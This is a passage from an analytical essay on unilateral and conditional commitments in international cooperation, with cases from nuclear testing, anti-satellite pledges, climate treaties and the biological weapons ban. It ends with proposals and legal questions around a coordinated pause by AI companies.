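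The bargaining record fits Hoel's warning only loosely. While the pause lasted, the United States benefited from Soviet restraint without giving anything in return, so it had little reason to bargain for it. Formal talks on testing began in November 1987 with how to verify older, partial limits, as Washington wanted, and left a complete ban for later. But the Soviet Union was testing again by then, and Gorbachev was also making concessions in other arms talks, so the pause may not explain this concession.

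The Soviet Union announced another pause in nuclear testing in October 1991, and a year later Congress imposed one on the United States. Gorbachev's example was much the same as before, but testing had become less valuable to the Americans, who no longer faced an arms race and had less need of new warheads.

### The pledge against anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022 the United States pledged, without waiting for other countries to agree, not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. Canada followed within weeks, and by the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union.

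Only four countries had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile in such a test: the United States, Russia, China and India. The 36 states that made the pledge besides the United States were therefore not giving up a proven weapon, though a few may have given up a realistic option. Japan, for instance, has warships that carry interceptors from the same family as the one the United States used against a satellite in 2008. Most of the others pledged not to do something they had neither the means nor the wish to do.

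The United States also gave up little. It had already proved that it could destroy a satellite, and it depended on satellites more than any other country, so it had a strong interest in avoiding debris. The pledge left it free to build and keep anti-satellite missiles, and to test them without hitting anything. Other governments could learn that Washington wanted to avoid debris, but had little reason to conclude that it would accept painful limits on its weapons.

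In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Many governments that voted in favour never made the pledge themselves. Russia objected that the American proposal did not restrict existing weapons, and both Russia and China continued to favour their own draft treaty against weapons in space. A United Nations working group on threats in space ended in September 2023 without agreeing on a report.

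The United States gave up little by making the pledge, so it barely weakened its bargaining position. Washington could still offer limits on the missiles themselves in a later negotiation. The growing list of signatories may make a future test more embarrassing for the country that carries it out, which would be a benefit even if most signatories gave up nothing. But the example changed behaviour less than the count of 36 followers suggests, since the three states whose restraint mattered most had not joined by the end of 2023. If any of them stops testing, the pledge may not be the reason, because each has already shown that its weapon works.

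## The objection that reluctant partners cost everyone

Suppose the United States could press Russia, China and India hard enough to make them sign the pledge against anti-satellite tests. The 37 states that had already made it might have mixed feelings. A government that signs only to escape a penalty may read the pledge as narrowly as it can, oppose every attempt to extend it, or prepare new tests in secret. The reluctant-partner objection generalizes this worry in four steps:

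1. A member that joined under pressure did so to avoid a penalty and does not share the group's aim.
2. It will therefore do the minimum, dilute the rules, delay decisions or cheat.
3. All the members bear the cost of this behaviour.
4. That cost can exceed what the new member contributes.

### How unwilling members behave

A member's reasons for joining may not last. Gruber counted Italy and Britain as reluctant members of the European Monetary System, and in September 1992 speculation against their currencies drove both out of its exchange-rate mechanism. Italy rejoined in 1996 and later adopted the euro, while Britain never returned. Membership can also create supporters, as when tanker owners who had paid for double hulls wanted their competitors to pay for them too. But a group often writes its most important rules early, before a reluctant member has time to change its mind.

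Military coalitions provide some evidence of how members behave when they have little interest in the aim. In *Buying Allies* (2019), Marina Henke examines seven operations, from the Korean War to the African Union's mission in Somalia, and finds that the states keenest on an operation commonly pay others to take part. Some payments cover the cost of sending troops, while others, such as debt relief or a trade agreement, are unrelated to the operation. The recipients include states that could not otherwise afford to take part, states whose presence the organizers consider essential, and opportunists who see a chance to bargain.

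Henke notes that forces with no motive of their own have had problems of commitment, cohesion, agility and discipline. Their governments may also use their position to extract further concessions instead of doing all they can to end the fighting. This supports the objection. However, paid allies are not quite reluctant partners in Gruber's sense, because a large enough payment leaves them better off than if there had been no war to join.

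Reluctant partners do not always perform badly. South Korea received large American payments for fighting in Vietnam, where it had about 50,000 soldiers at the peak, and American commanders generally thought well of them. Sometimes the organizers mainly want the legitimacy that comes from another country taking part, and a country can provide much of that by sending forty soldiers and keeping them in camp.

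A group can also enforce its rules, but it has to penalize countries that do too little, whether or not they have signed. If the penalty applied only to countries that had not signed, a country could escape it by signing and then doing nothing. The European carbon border charge depends on what countries do, because a steelmaker gets credit only for a carbon price that its country has really imposed, regardless of whether its government likes the policy.

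Enforcement works less well when the group can't see what its members are doing, and it doesn't prevent obstruction that the rules allow. A member that votes against a stricter limit, or asks for another year of study, is using a right that came with membership. The group has to be careful about which rights it grants if it wants to limit such obstruction.

### The price of one more member

Suppose four willing members each do 10 units of work, for a total of 40. A fifth actor, which now does nothing, will join only if the requirement falls to 7 units for everyone. Five members doing 7 units each produce 35, so the group loses 5 units by admitting the newcomer, even if it keeps its word. The group would break even at 8 units each, since five members would then produce 40.

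With *n* willing members doing *d* each, the break-even duty is *nd*/(*n* + 1). For forty members doing 10 each, it is about 9.8, so a large group can lower everyone's duty only slightly to attract one more member of ordinary size before its total falls. A large newcomer justifies a bigger concession. If the fifth actor were as big as the other four together, it would add 28 units at a duty of 7, raising the total to 56, and the group would still break even at a duty of 5. A newcomer that would have done something anyway justifies a smaller concession. If a fifth actor of ordinary size would do 2 units outside the group, the break-even duty rises from 8 to 8.4.

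| | Total effort | Lowest effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Four do 10, the fifth stays out and does nothing** | 40 | 0 |
| **All five do 7** | 35 | 7 |
| **All five do 8** | 40 | 8 |
| **Four do 10, the fifth does 7** | 47 | 7 |
| **Four do 7, the fifth promises 7 and does nothing** | 28 | 0 |

If safety depends on the least careful actor (the weakest-link rule), admitting the fifth at a duty of 7 improves safety even though total effort falls from 40 to 35, because the lowest effort rises from 0 to 7. The 3 units that each willing member gives up were not protecting anyone. If safety instead depends on the best single effort, admitting the fifth reduces safety, because the highest effort falls from 10 to 7.

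The weakest-link defence of reluctant partners fails if those partners cheat. If the fifth actor gets everyone's duty lowered and then does nothing, the lowest effort is still 0 and the total has fallen to 28. The willing members would have been better off leaving it out. They can safely count on a higher minimum effort only if they can check that the newcomer is doing its share.

Giving members different duties can avoid much of this loss. If the fifth actor is willing to do 7, there seems to be little reason for the other four to do less than 10 each. The five would then produce 47 units, or 40 if the fifth cheated and did nothing. The objection is therefore strongest when everyone must follow the same rule, or when the newcomer refuses to join unless the others do less.

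The willing members may also be unable to succeed alone. *The Incentives to Participate in and the Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, an OECD working paper, uses a model of the economy and the climate to find which groups of countries could keep greenhouse gases below the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2100. Only coalitions that included every large emitting region could do so. A large emitter may therefore do more harm outside a coalition than as a reluctant member.

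But none of those coalitions is stable in the same model. Everyone could gain from full cooperation if the winners compensated the losers, but the total gain is too small to remove every region's temptation to free-ride. A coalition therefore can't be confident of keeping the reluctant members it needs.

### Breadth against depth

Political scientists discuss a similar problem as a trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many states join) and its depth (how much it requires of them). In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that organizations that start small tend to become deeper than those that start with many members. They recommend beginning with committed states and admitting laggards once they are willing to do more.

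Their reasoning comes from a model in which the members vote on a single policy for everyone. Suppose eleven states would like to cut pollution by amounts running from 1 to 11. If all of them join and a simple majority decides, they will settle on 6, the preference of the state in the middle. If only the five keenest join, they will settle on 9. (The original model requires a two-thirds majority, but works in much the same way.)

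Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the trade-off to the assumption that everyone must adopt the same policy. Under that assumption, a state that wanted to cut by 11 can relax to 9 and still comply. In the example, the five members of the smaller treaty cut by 9 each, or 45 in total, and the six outsiders cut by the 21 they would have chosen anyway. The total of 66 is the same as when all eleven join and cut by 6 each, and the same as with no treaty.

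Most treaties allow more variety. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different emission limits for different countries. Gilligan therefore models states that negotiate a separate limit for each member. In his main example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and a fifth, the laggard, would emit 2.

| | The four states' emissions | The laggard's emissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
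| **No treaty** | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| **Treaty among the four** | 1.47 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| **Treaty among all five** | 0.84 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

The laggard cuts its emissions by only a third, but the others do more when it joins. Its cut benefits them, so they will accept stricter limits and still prefer the treaty to having none. The state that drafts the treaty therefore asks three of them to reduce their emissions to 0.11 each, compared with 0.33 in the treaty that leaves the laggard out. The drafting state lets itself emit slightly more, but not enough to cancel the gain.

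This is a good answer to the claim that laggards necessarily dilute an agreement, but a weaker one to the full objection, because the laggard in Gilligan's model greatly prefers the treaty to the status quo and so is not a reluctant partner. It would most like to stay out while the others cut emissions, but Gilligan rules this out by assuming that the treaty fails if any invited state refuses. He also assumes that members can see one another cheating and will retaliate. A laggard that hides its emissions, or uses its vote to block later improvements, could still do the others a great deal of harm.

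Some agreements need a common policy. Countries that share a currency must accept the same interest rate, and the European Union set conditions on deficits and inflation before letting countries into its monetary union. Gilligan suggests that these conditions may have been a way to keep out states that preferred higher inflation. In such cases, the advice to admit laggards late makes sense.

Later research has mostly complicated the supposed trade-off. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call it too simple and probably misleading, because an agreement can be deep in several ways. A government might dislike precise obligations, for instance, but welcome the financial help that comes with them. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that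 large groups with diverse preferences have trouble agreeing on deep cooperation at first, but expect the difficulty to disappear in follow-up agreements.

New members may instead cause trouble later, once they have a say in decisions. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines this possibility in the world trading system, whose members decide by consensus. Each new member is therefore another government that can block a decision, and the founders can't easily take that right away once they have granted it.

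Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that separate terms for each state take more work to negotiate than a single agreement, but that a single agreement wastes incentives by offering the same deal to states with very different costs. A group might accept the extra work if the alternative is to reduce everybody's duties for the sake of one member.

A coalition can also pay a reluctant state for its efforts without admitting it as a member. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, model a coalition that pays outsiders to cut their emissions. The outsiders cut more than otherwise identical members but get lower payoffs. The coalition avoids giving the outsiders a vote, but they have to trust it to pay. Since it may renegotiate its plans at any time, they have little reason to believe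 promises of payment far in the future. If it renegotiates in every period, it can get larger cuts from them only by paying in the same period.

### The United States and the Paris Agreement

A member can also become reluctant after joining freely. The United States helped to create the 2015 Paris climate agreement, but by 2017 its president opposed the agreement. Kemp (2017) argued in *Better out than in* that a hostile United States could do more damage as a member than as an outsider.

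Kemp also made this argument in The Conversation's *The world will be better off if Trump withdraws*. The agreement requires governments to submit climate pledges but not to fulfil them or provide a particular amount of aid, so he argued that leaving would change neither American emissions nor American funding. Staying would let American negotiators weaken or obstruct the agreement's detailed rules, which governments still had to write. Kemp also doubted that other countries would follow the United States out. He thought they were more likely to lose faith in the agreement if they watched a member break its pledge without consequences.

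The Council on Foreign Relations published a similar view after President Trump announced the withdrawal. It would have preferred a constructive American role, but thought the administration had considered only leaving the agreement or undermining it from within. Those are the right options to compare when a partner is reluctant, because the group usually can't choose to have a more willing member in the same seat.

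The first withdrawal was a weak test of Kemp's argument because the agreement's terms prevented the United States from leaving until November 2020. American negotiators were therefore still present when governments adopted most of the detailed rules in 2018. That year the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to welcome a major scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, but it did not prevent agreement on the rules, so Kemp's fear of obstruction was only partly borne out. As he had expected, no other country left the agreement during Trump's first term.

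The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, but Trump ordered a second withdrawal after returning to office in January 2025. A year later he also ordered his government to leave the agreement's parent treaty, the United Nations climate convention, according to Westrate's *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026). In 2025 the United States sent no official delegation to the annual climate conference for the first time since the conferences began, Outlook India reported in *The US Did Not Send An Official Delegation To COP* (2025). It was also absent from the next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026.

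The Antalya talks ended without an overall political agreement, the first such failure since 2009, even though there was no American obstruction. This suggests that American obstruction was not the main obstacle, since other reluctant members still held a veto. Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, names Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia as the main opponents of any explicit call to phase out fossil fuels. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable island states then rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels at all.

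The hoped-for new leaders did not appear either. Kemp had suggested that an American exit might encourage Europe and China to work together. According to The Korea Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?* (2026), China attended the Antalya talks but kept a low profile, and James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean delegation, complained that no major power had enough standing to bring the two sides together. This suggests that Kemp overestimated what the others would achieve without the United States, though it doesn't prove him wrong, because a hostile American delegation might have made things worse.

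Willing members can refuse a diluted agreement, though. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the European Union refused to accept a weak text for the sake of consensus. As a result, there was no common text, although governments adopted separate decisions on other matters. Countries that want to go further can also meet elsewhere, and about 90 were expected at a conference on moving away from fossil fuels the following year. They can act without Saudi Arabia's consent, but their decisions won't bind Saudi Arabia.

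### The ban on biological weapons

The history of biological weapons is harder for defenders of broad membership to explain, because a founding member secretly violated the treaty on a vast scale. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and restrict its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

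The United States gave up less than it might seem by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons had much military value, because germs act slowly, the weather can carry them in the wrong direction, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States also had a selfish reason to discourage biological weapons, which might let a much poorer country threaten American cities. Nixon could therefore accept his commitment even if no other country followed.

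Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons shortly before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons in the same treaty, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but has no system of inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

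The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines but also worked on weapons. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked with anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

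Foreign governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The American and British governments confronted Moscow privately the next year. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued and ordered it to stop. British and American experts visited some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them.

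The Soviet Union was not a clear case of a partner that joined under pressure. The United States had already disarmed and had no large penalty ready if Moscow refused to sign. Joining a treaty without inspections also required little of the Soviet government. The case shows how badly a member may behave when it doesn't share the treaty's aim and nobody can check on it, but it is weaker evidence that pressure itself leads members to cheat.

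Admitting the Soviet Union may not have made the treaty much weaker. Soviet leaders had long resisted foreign inspections, and the final text left out a provision in an early British draft that would have let the United Nations Secretary-General investigate the alleged use of biological weapons. But American officials also doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a weapons programme from legitimate work, since both use much of the same equipment. A treaty without the Soviet Union might have had stronger rules, but they would have applied to countries that posed a much smaller danger.

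Staying outside the treaty would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme either, because it dated from the 1920s and the government was willing to fund it even in secret. Membership may have done some harm by making others feel safer than they were. But it made the weapons less useful to Moscow, which could not openly threaten anyone with them, and gave the American and British governments a legal basis for their complaints after 1989. Unlike in the arithmetic above, Soviet membership did not reduce the other members' duties, because they had all agreed to the same total ban.

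On balance, the other countries would have gained little by leaving the Soviet Union out. It would have been a more serious mistake to assume that its signature had raised the lowest level of effort, which in the table was 0 whether or not Moscow signed. A country planning its vaccines and defences needed to assume that the least careful actor might still have the weapons.

Nixon had also failed to persuade some of the people he most needed to convince. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated to the United States in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States turned part of its old weapons centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland over to cancer research, but a foreign government could suspect that the work had moved elsewhere. The lack of inspections that helped the Soviets hide their cheating also made it hard for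 others to see that the Americans had stopped.

### The complaint of the member who was forced

A reluctant partner may have a complaint even if it never harms the other members. Suppose five neighbours must each pay 20 for a street lamp that costs 100. Four value the light at 40 each, so they each gain 20. The fifth goes to bed early and values it at only 5, so he loses 15. Economists call such a person a forced rider, because he has to pay for a public good that is not worth the price to him.

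The other four could have bought the lamp themselves for 25 each. They would have gained 15 each, and their neighbour would have gained 5. The combined gain is 65 either way, so making him pay only transfers 20 from him to the others. He has good reason to object to that, even though they have no reason to regret including him.

In his 1991 book *The Limits of Government*, the philosopher David Schmidtz distinguishes free-riders from honest holdouts, who decline to pay because they don't want the good at that price. Compulsion can leave free-riders better off if it makes everyone else pay too, but an honest holdout may get nothing from it that he would have chosen.

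In practice it is difficult to tell a free-rider from an honest holdout. A free-rider who values the lamp at 40 can claim to value it at 5. If the neighbours excuse everyone who claims not to want the light, they may not be able to afford it, but if they excuse nobody, they will sometimes charge an honest holdout. Governments face the same difficulty when a country says that an environmental agreement would cost it more than it would gain.

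The holdout has a weaker complaint if he is causing the problem. If the fifth neighbour fills the street with smoke by burning rubbish, the others might reasonably make him stop even if he doesn't mind the smell, because they are asking him to stop harming them, not just to help pay for clean air. Likewise, an airline that refuses unscreened bags from a partner is protecting itself from a danger the partner creates.

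Climate policy involves both kinds of claim. Vasilopoulos reports that at Antalya the Saudi negotiator argued that Arab countries had produced less than 2 per cent of historical emissions and that rich industrial countries should bear the main responsibility. This argument about fair shares doesn't make a country's current emissions harmless, but the size of the country's duty can still be unfair. In Nordhaus's climate club, members that gain could compensate losers such as South Africa, much as richer countries helped poorer ones under the Montreal Protocol.

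Pressure is hardest to defend when it does nothing to advance the shared aim. In one version of the model by Miller and Watson, coalition members can demand money from outsiders before anyone does any work and threaten to punish those who refuse. The outsiders may pay, and the members may welcome the money, but the payment doesn't lead to any extra emission cuts.

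## Commitments conditional on what others do

An actor can offer to do more only if its rivals do more too, instead of pressing them. In the worked example with two actors whose efforts add up, suppose A offers to do 2.4 if B does 2.4, and to keep doing 2 otherwise. B accepts because it gets 28.8 if it does and 28 if it refuses. When A committed to 2.4 unconditionally, B could get 29.52 by cutting back. The condition stops B from free-riding, but B can still refuse and keep the 28 it had before, so it does not become a reluctant partner.

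A's threat to do only 2 is easy to believe because 2 is its best response if B refuses. Its promise is harder to believe because, once B does 2.4, A would gain 0.72 by cutting back to 1.8. B should therefore accept only if breaking the promise would also cause A a loss greater than 0.72.

### The main forms

Conditional commitments differ in what sets off the duty and in what happens if nothing does.

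| Form | A's duty begins when | If that never happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching** | Another actor acts, and A's duty grows with what that actor does | A does what it would have done anyway |
| **Threshold pledge** | A stated number of actors have signed | The signatures have no effect |
| **Assurance contract** | Pledges reach a target by a deadline | Contributors keep their money or get it back |
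| **Minimum-participation clause** | Enough states have ratified a treaty | The treaty never takes effect |
| **Lapsing step** | A announces it | A stops on the date it named |

A can promise to match whatever B contributes instead of committing to a fixed amount. Each unit from B then raises the total by two, and B chooses to contribute 2.4.

A threshold pledge takes effect once enough people sign, and an assurance contract takes effect once contributions reach a set level, as in a crowdfunding campaign that refunds everyone if it misses its target. A minimum-participation clause is a threshold written into a treaty, often based on the size of the participating countries as well as their number, as in the Montreal Protocol.

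A lapsing step is the only form in which A takes a loss before anyone else has agreed to anything. Suppose A does 2.4 for a year and will return to 2 unless B has matched it by then. B gets 29.52 during that year, so it waits until the deadline, when it must choose between 28.8 a year if it matches A and 28 if it doesn't. If B matches, A loses 1 in the first year and gains 0.8 in each later year, so it is ahead by the third. The Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985 began in this form, but each extension gave Washington reason to expect another.

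### I will if you will

David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued for reciprocal climate commitments in a 2015 article, which appears again in *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017). They imagine ten selfish players with $10 each, who pledge money to a common pot. A referee enforces the pledges, doubles the pot and divides it equally. Each dollar returns only 20 cents to the player who gave it, so nobody pledges anything if everyone must pay exactly what they pledged.

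The next version of the game changes one rule, so that every player pays only as much as the lowest pledge. A player who pledges $10 now ends up with $10 at worst, if somebody else pledges nothing, and $20 at best. Pledging the full amount can't hurt and may help, so all ten do it and each finishes with $20, even though the referee is no stricter and the players are just as greedy as before.

The result depends on the players being alike. When all ten players give a dollar each, every player gets $2 back, so a player who values the benefit less than half as much as the others will pledge nothing, and the rule then reduces everyone else's payment to nothing. The other nine would do better to leave him out, because they would finish with $18 each even though he would still take his share of the pot.

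MacKay and his co-authors propose a common minimum price on carbon. A coalition of willing countries would set the price by a large-majority vote, so that the least willing member could not control it, and a fund would help poorer members. They compare letting each country choose its own pledge to letting drivers choose their own speed limits, which would leave the police nothing useful to enforce. The Kyoto negotiators considered at least ten formulas for a shared commitment but could not agree on one, and national pledges ranged from an 8 per cent cut in emissions to a 10 per cent rise.

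Experiments support part of the argument. When Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, about half gave more when the others gave more, while nearly a third gave nothing regardless. Most of the first group still gave a little less than the others did. This helps explain why people contribute something in the first round of such games and then less as they see others holding back, a pattern Cramton and colleagues stress. Because informal matching tends to pull contributions down, a referee who enforces commitments matters more than the slogan suggests.

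In another experiment the book cites, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players form organizations that bound their members to contribute. Smaller organizations could have been profitable, but players mostly formed ones that included everybody. They seem to have disliked working for the benefit of outsiders, even when they would have profited themselves.

### How many must sign

Suppose that in the ten-player game each signatory gives its whole $10 once the number of signatories reaches a threshold, and the outsiders give nothing.

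| Signatures needed | Each signatory ends with | Each outsider ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | $12 | $22 | $160 |
| **8** | $16 | $26 | $180 |
| **10** | $20 | No outsiders | $200 |

Five signatories would only break even. If the agreement requires more than five, a player whose signature completes it gains by signing, but one who signs later pays $10 to get $2 back. The number who sign therefore tends to equal the number required. Klis (2015), in *Essays on Externalities and International Cooperation*, describes an earlier model in which setting a minimum number of signatories improves on an agreement with no minimum, provided the minimum is larger than the group that would have formed anyway.

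Requiring all ten gives every player a veto, although it looks best in the table. Klis shows that when an agreement must set the same terms for everyone and costs differ enough, the best minimum number of members is smaller than the whole group, because the keener members no longer need the consent of those who find it hardest to contribute. She also reports that identical countries may choose a minimum below full membership, since each hopes to stay out.

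The United States Constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, so the willing states could begin without the others. Rhode Island, whose voters had rejected it in 1788, joined last and only under threat of exclusion. It ratified in May 1790, days after the Senate voted to cut off its trade with the other states.

A threshold can also give one late signatory great bargaining power. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including developed countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

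### Weaknesses and replies

If A will act only after B has, and B only after A has, neither will move, even if both are sincere. They can solve this by signing a contract under which both duties begin together. Waiting is harder to prevent when an agreement needs only six of ten players, because each would rather be one of the four who stay out. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that the organizer of an assurance contract, which binds those who sign only if enough others do too, should pay them a bonus if too few people sign. Even someone who expects the effort to fail then gains by signing, although somebody has to fund the bonus.

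A condition is also useless if nobody can tell whether the others have met it. If B accepts A's offer but secretly does only 1.8, A gets 27, which is less than the 28 it had at the start. A should therefore make the offer only if it thinks B is at least 56 per cent likely to keep its word. A can make that more likely by tying the condition to something easy to check. MacKay and his co-authors favour a carbon price partly because countries can compare prices more easily than efforts to cut emissions.

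An actor may set its condition so high that it never has to do anything. If A offers 2.4 in return for 3, B would get only 26.64 by accepting, so it refuses and the total stays at 4. The most A can ask for without B refusing is about 2.67. A may ask for more because it misjudged B, or because it wanted to look willing without having to act. Matching reduces this problem because A still responds in part to a partial effort by B, and B can test A's sincerity by making a small move.

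A conditional offer is weak evidence of its maker's convictions, and this weakness is the hardest to remove. Hermalin's leader proved her sincerity by doing extra work, whereas an actor that expects a refusal can make a generous conditional offer without giving anything up. A can address this by combining a small unconditional step with a larger conditional one. If A does 2.1 whatever happens and offers to do 2.4 if B does the same, B gets 28.4 by refusing and 28.8 by accepting, so B still accepts. A loses about 0.2 if B refuses, which makes the offer some evidence of A's sincerity. If the unconditional step exceeds about 2.2, B prefers to refuse and free-ride.

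### Proposals for AI companies and researchers

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which a failed test triggers a pause. Developers test their most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume only after someone has investigated the danger and the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

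Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, an auditor that all the developers hire, or the law. They think the shared auditor offers the best balance between desirability and feasibility. Under a contract, a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. They also warn that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and that a single developer outside the scheme might cause severe harm. They leave open what should count as failing a test and which models are similar enough to stop, so the auditor would have to settle the questions the companies are most likely to disagree on.

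*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a threshold pledge for employees. If at least N employees at each leading laboratory signed, every signatory would pause their work on making AI more capable for at least K months. The proposal leaves both numbers open and lists seven laboratories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A website would publish the number of signatures at each laboratory without naming the laboratories, and would keep the signatories' names secret until the pledge took effect.

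Secrecy deals well with the fear of going first, since a researcher risks little by signing a pledge that fails. But requiring N signatures at *every* laboratory lets the most reluctant workforce block the pledge, and Chinese researchers may face the greatest risks. Signatories could lose their jobs once the pledge took effect, and foreign employees in the United States might then have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. A researcher who signed and then kept working would face no penalty. The organizers would also have to verify each person's employment without alerting the employer, which the proposal lists as an unsolved problem.

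Nobody has launched the pledge, and it is unclear how many would sign. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to help build the means to control the pace of AI development. But according to Fortune (2026), the statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

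The heads of two leading AI companies had come closer to a conditional offer in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. A Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He replied, "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer slower progress but, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, objected that an enforceable agreement with "geopolitical adversaries" would be very hard to reach. He added that he was confident he and Hassabis could work things out between themselves if the United States stopped selling those adversaries advanced chips.

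Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma. Their words fit equally well with a stag hunt, in which each company would want to stop once its rivals really had. Hassabis's answer suggests a stag hunt, but supporting a pause in an interview requires no sacrifice, and neither man said what would trigger a pause or who would verify it.

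Anthropic went a little further in June 2026, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The statement included a condition, but it expressed only an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment.

### Whether American law allows a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a court might put a joint pause in this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

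Even a court willing to weigh the benefits might not count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to it in the case of AI, since AI's worst risks fall on people who never bought the product. But a company that guessed wrong could face years of litigation and have to pay triple damages.

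The legal risk of a pause depends on its form. A company that stops on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a contract between rivals, though a court may still notice that one company's failed test stops another's work. Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective but also help to prove that an agreement exists. Unconditional commitments therefore carry less legal risk, but they are also the easiest for rivals to exploit.

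A public conditional offer may also carry legal risk. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots soon filed a proposed class action, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to make their products less valuable. According to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*, the complaint uses the essay and the replies as its main evidence of coordination. The claim may well fail, because publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such exchanges.

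Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that established companies want protection from newcomers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds that other current and former officials also doubt the need for an exemption, because existing law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. But the 2014 official statement it offers as a model covers sharing technical information about cyberattacks, and does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop their products.

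A company could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The department revived its programme for such requests in July 2026, but a month later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Even if the department approved a plan, private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue.

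The surest solution would be a statute requiring every developer to stop at a specified level of danger, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also replace a conditional promise with a rule that applies to all of them. However, an American statute could not by itself stop developers in China, the rivals Amodei had most in mind when he said an agreement would be so hard to enforce.

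## Formal models of one AI company slowing first

A company can slow down alone even without a law or contract to rely on. Three mathematical models published between July and November 2026 help predict how its rivals would respond. In all three, companies earn more by being ahead and share the risk of a catastrophe that would end everyone's profits. The models give very different answers, mainly because they differ in what they assume rivals can see and do once one company has slowed.

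### Three companies that choose their speed once

Gan models a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies gives 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research, picks a share for capability research that it keeps for the whole period, and gives the rest to customers.

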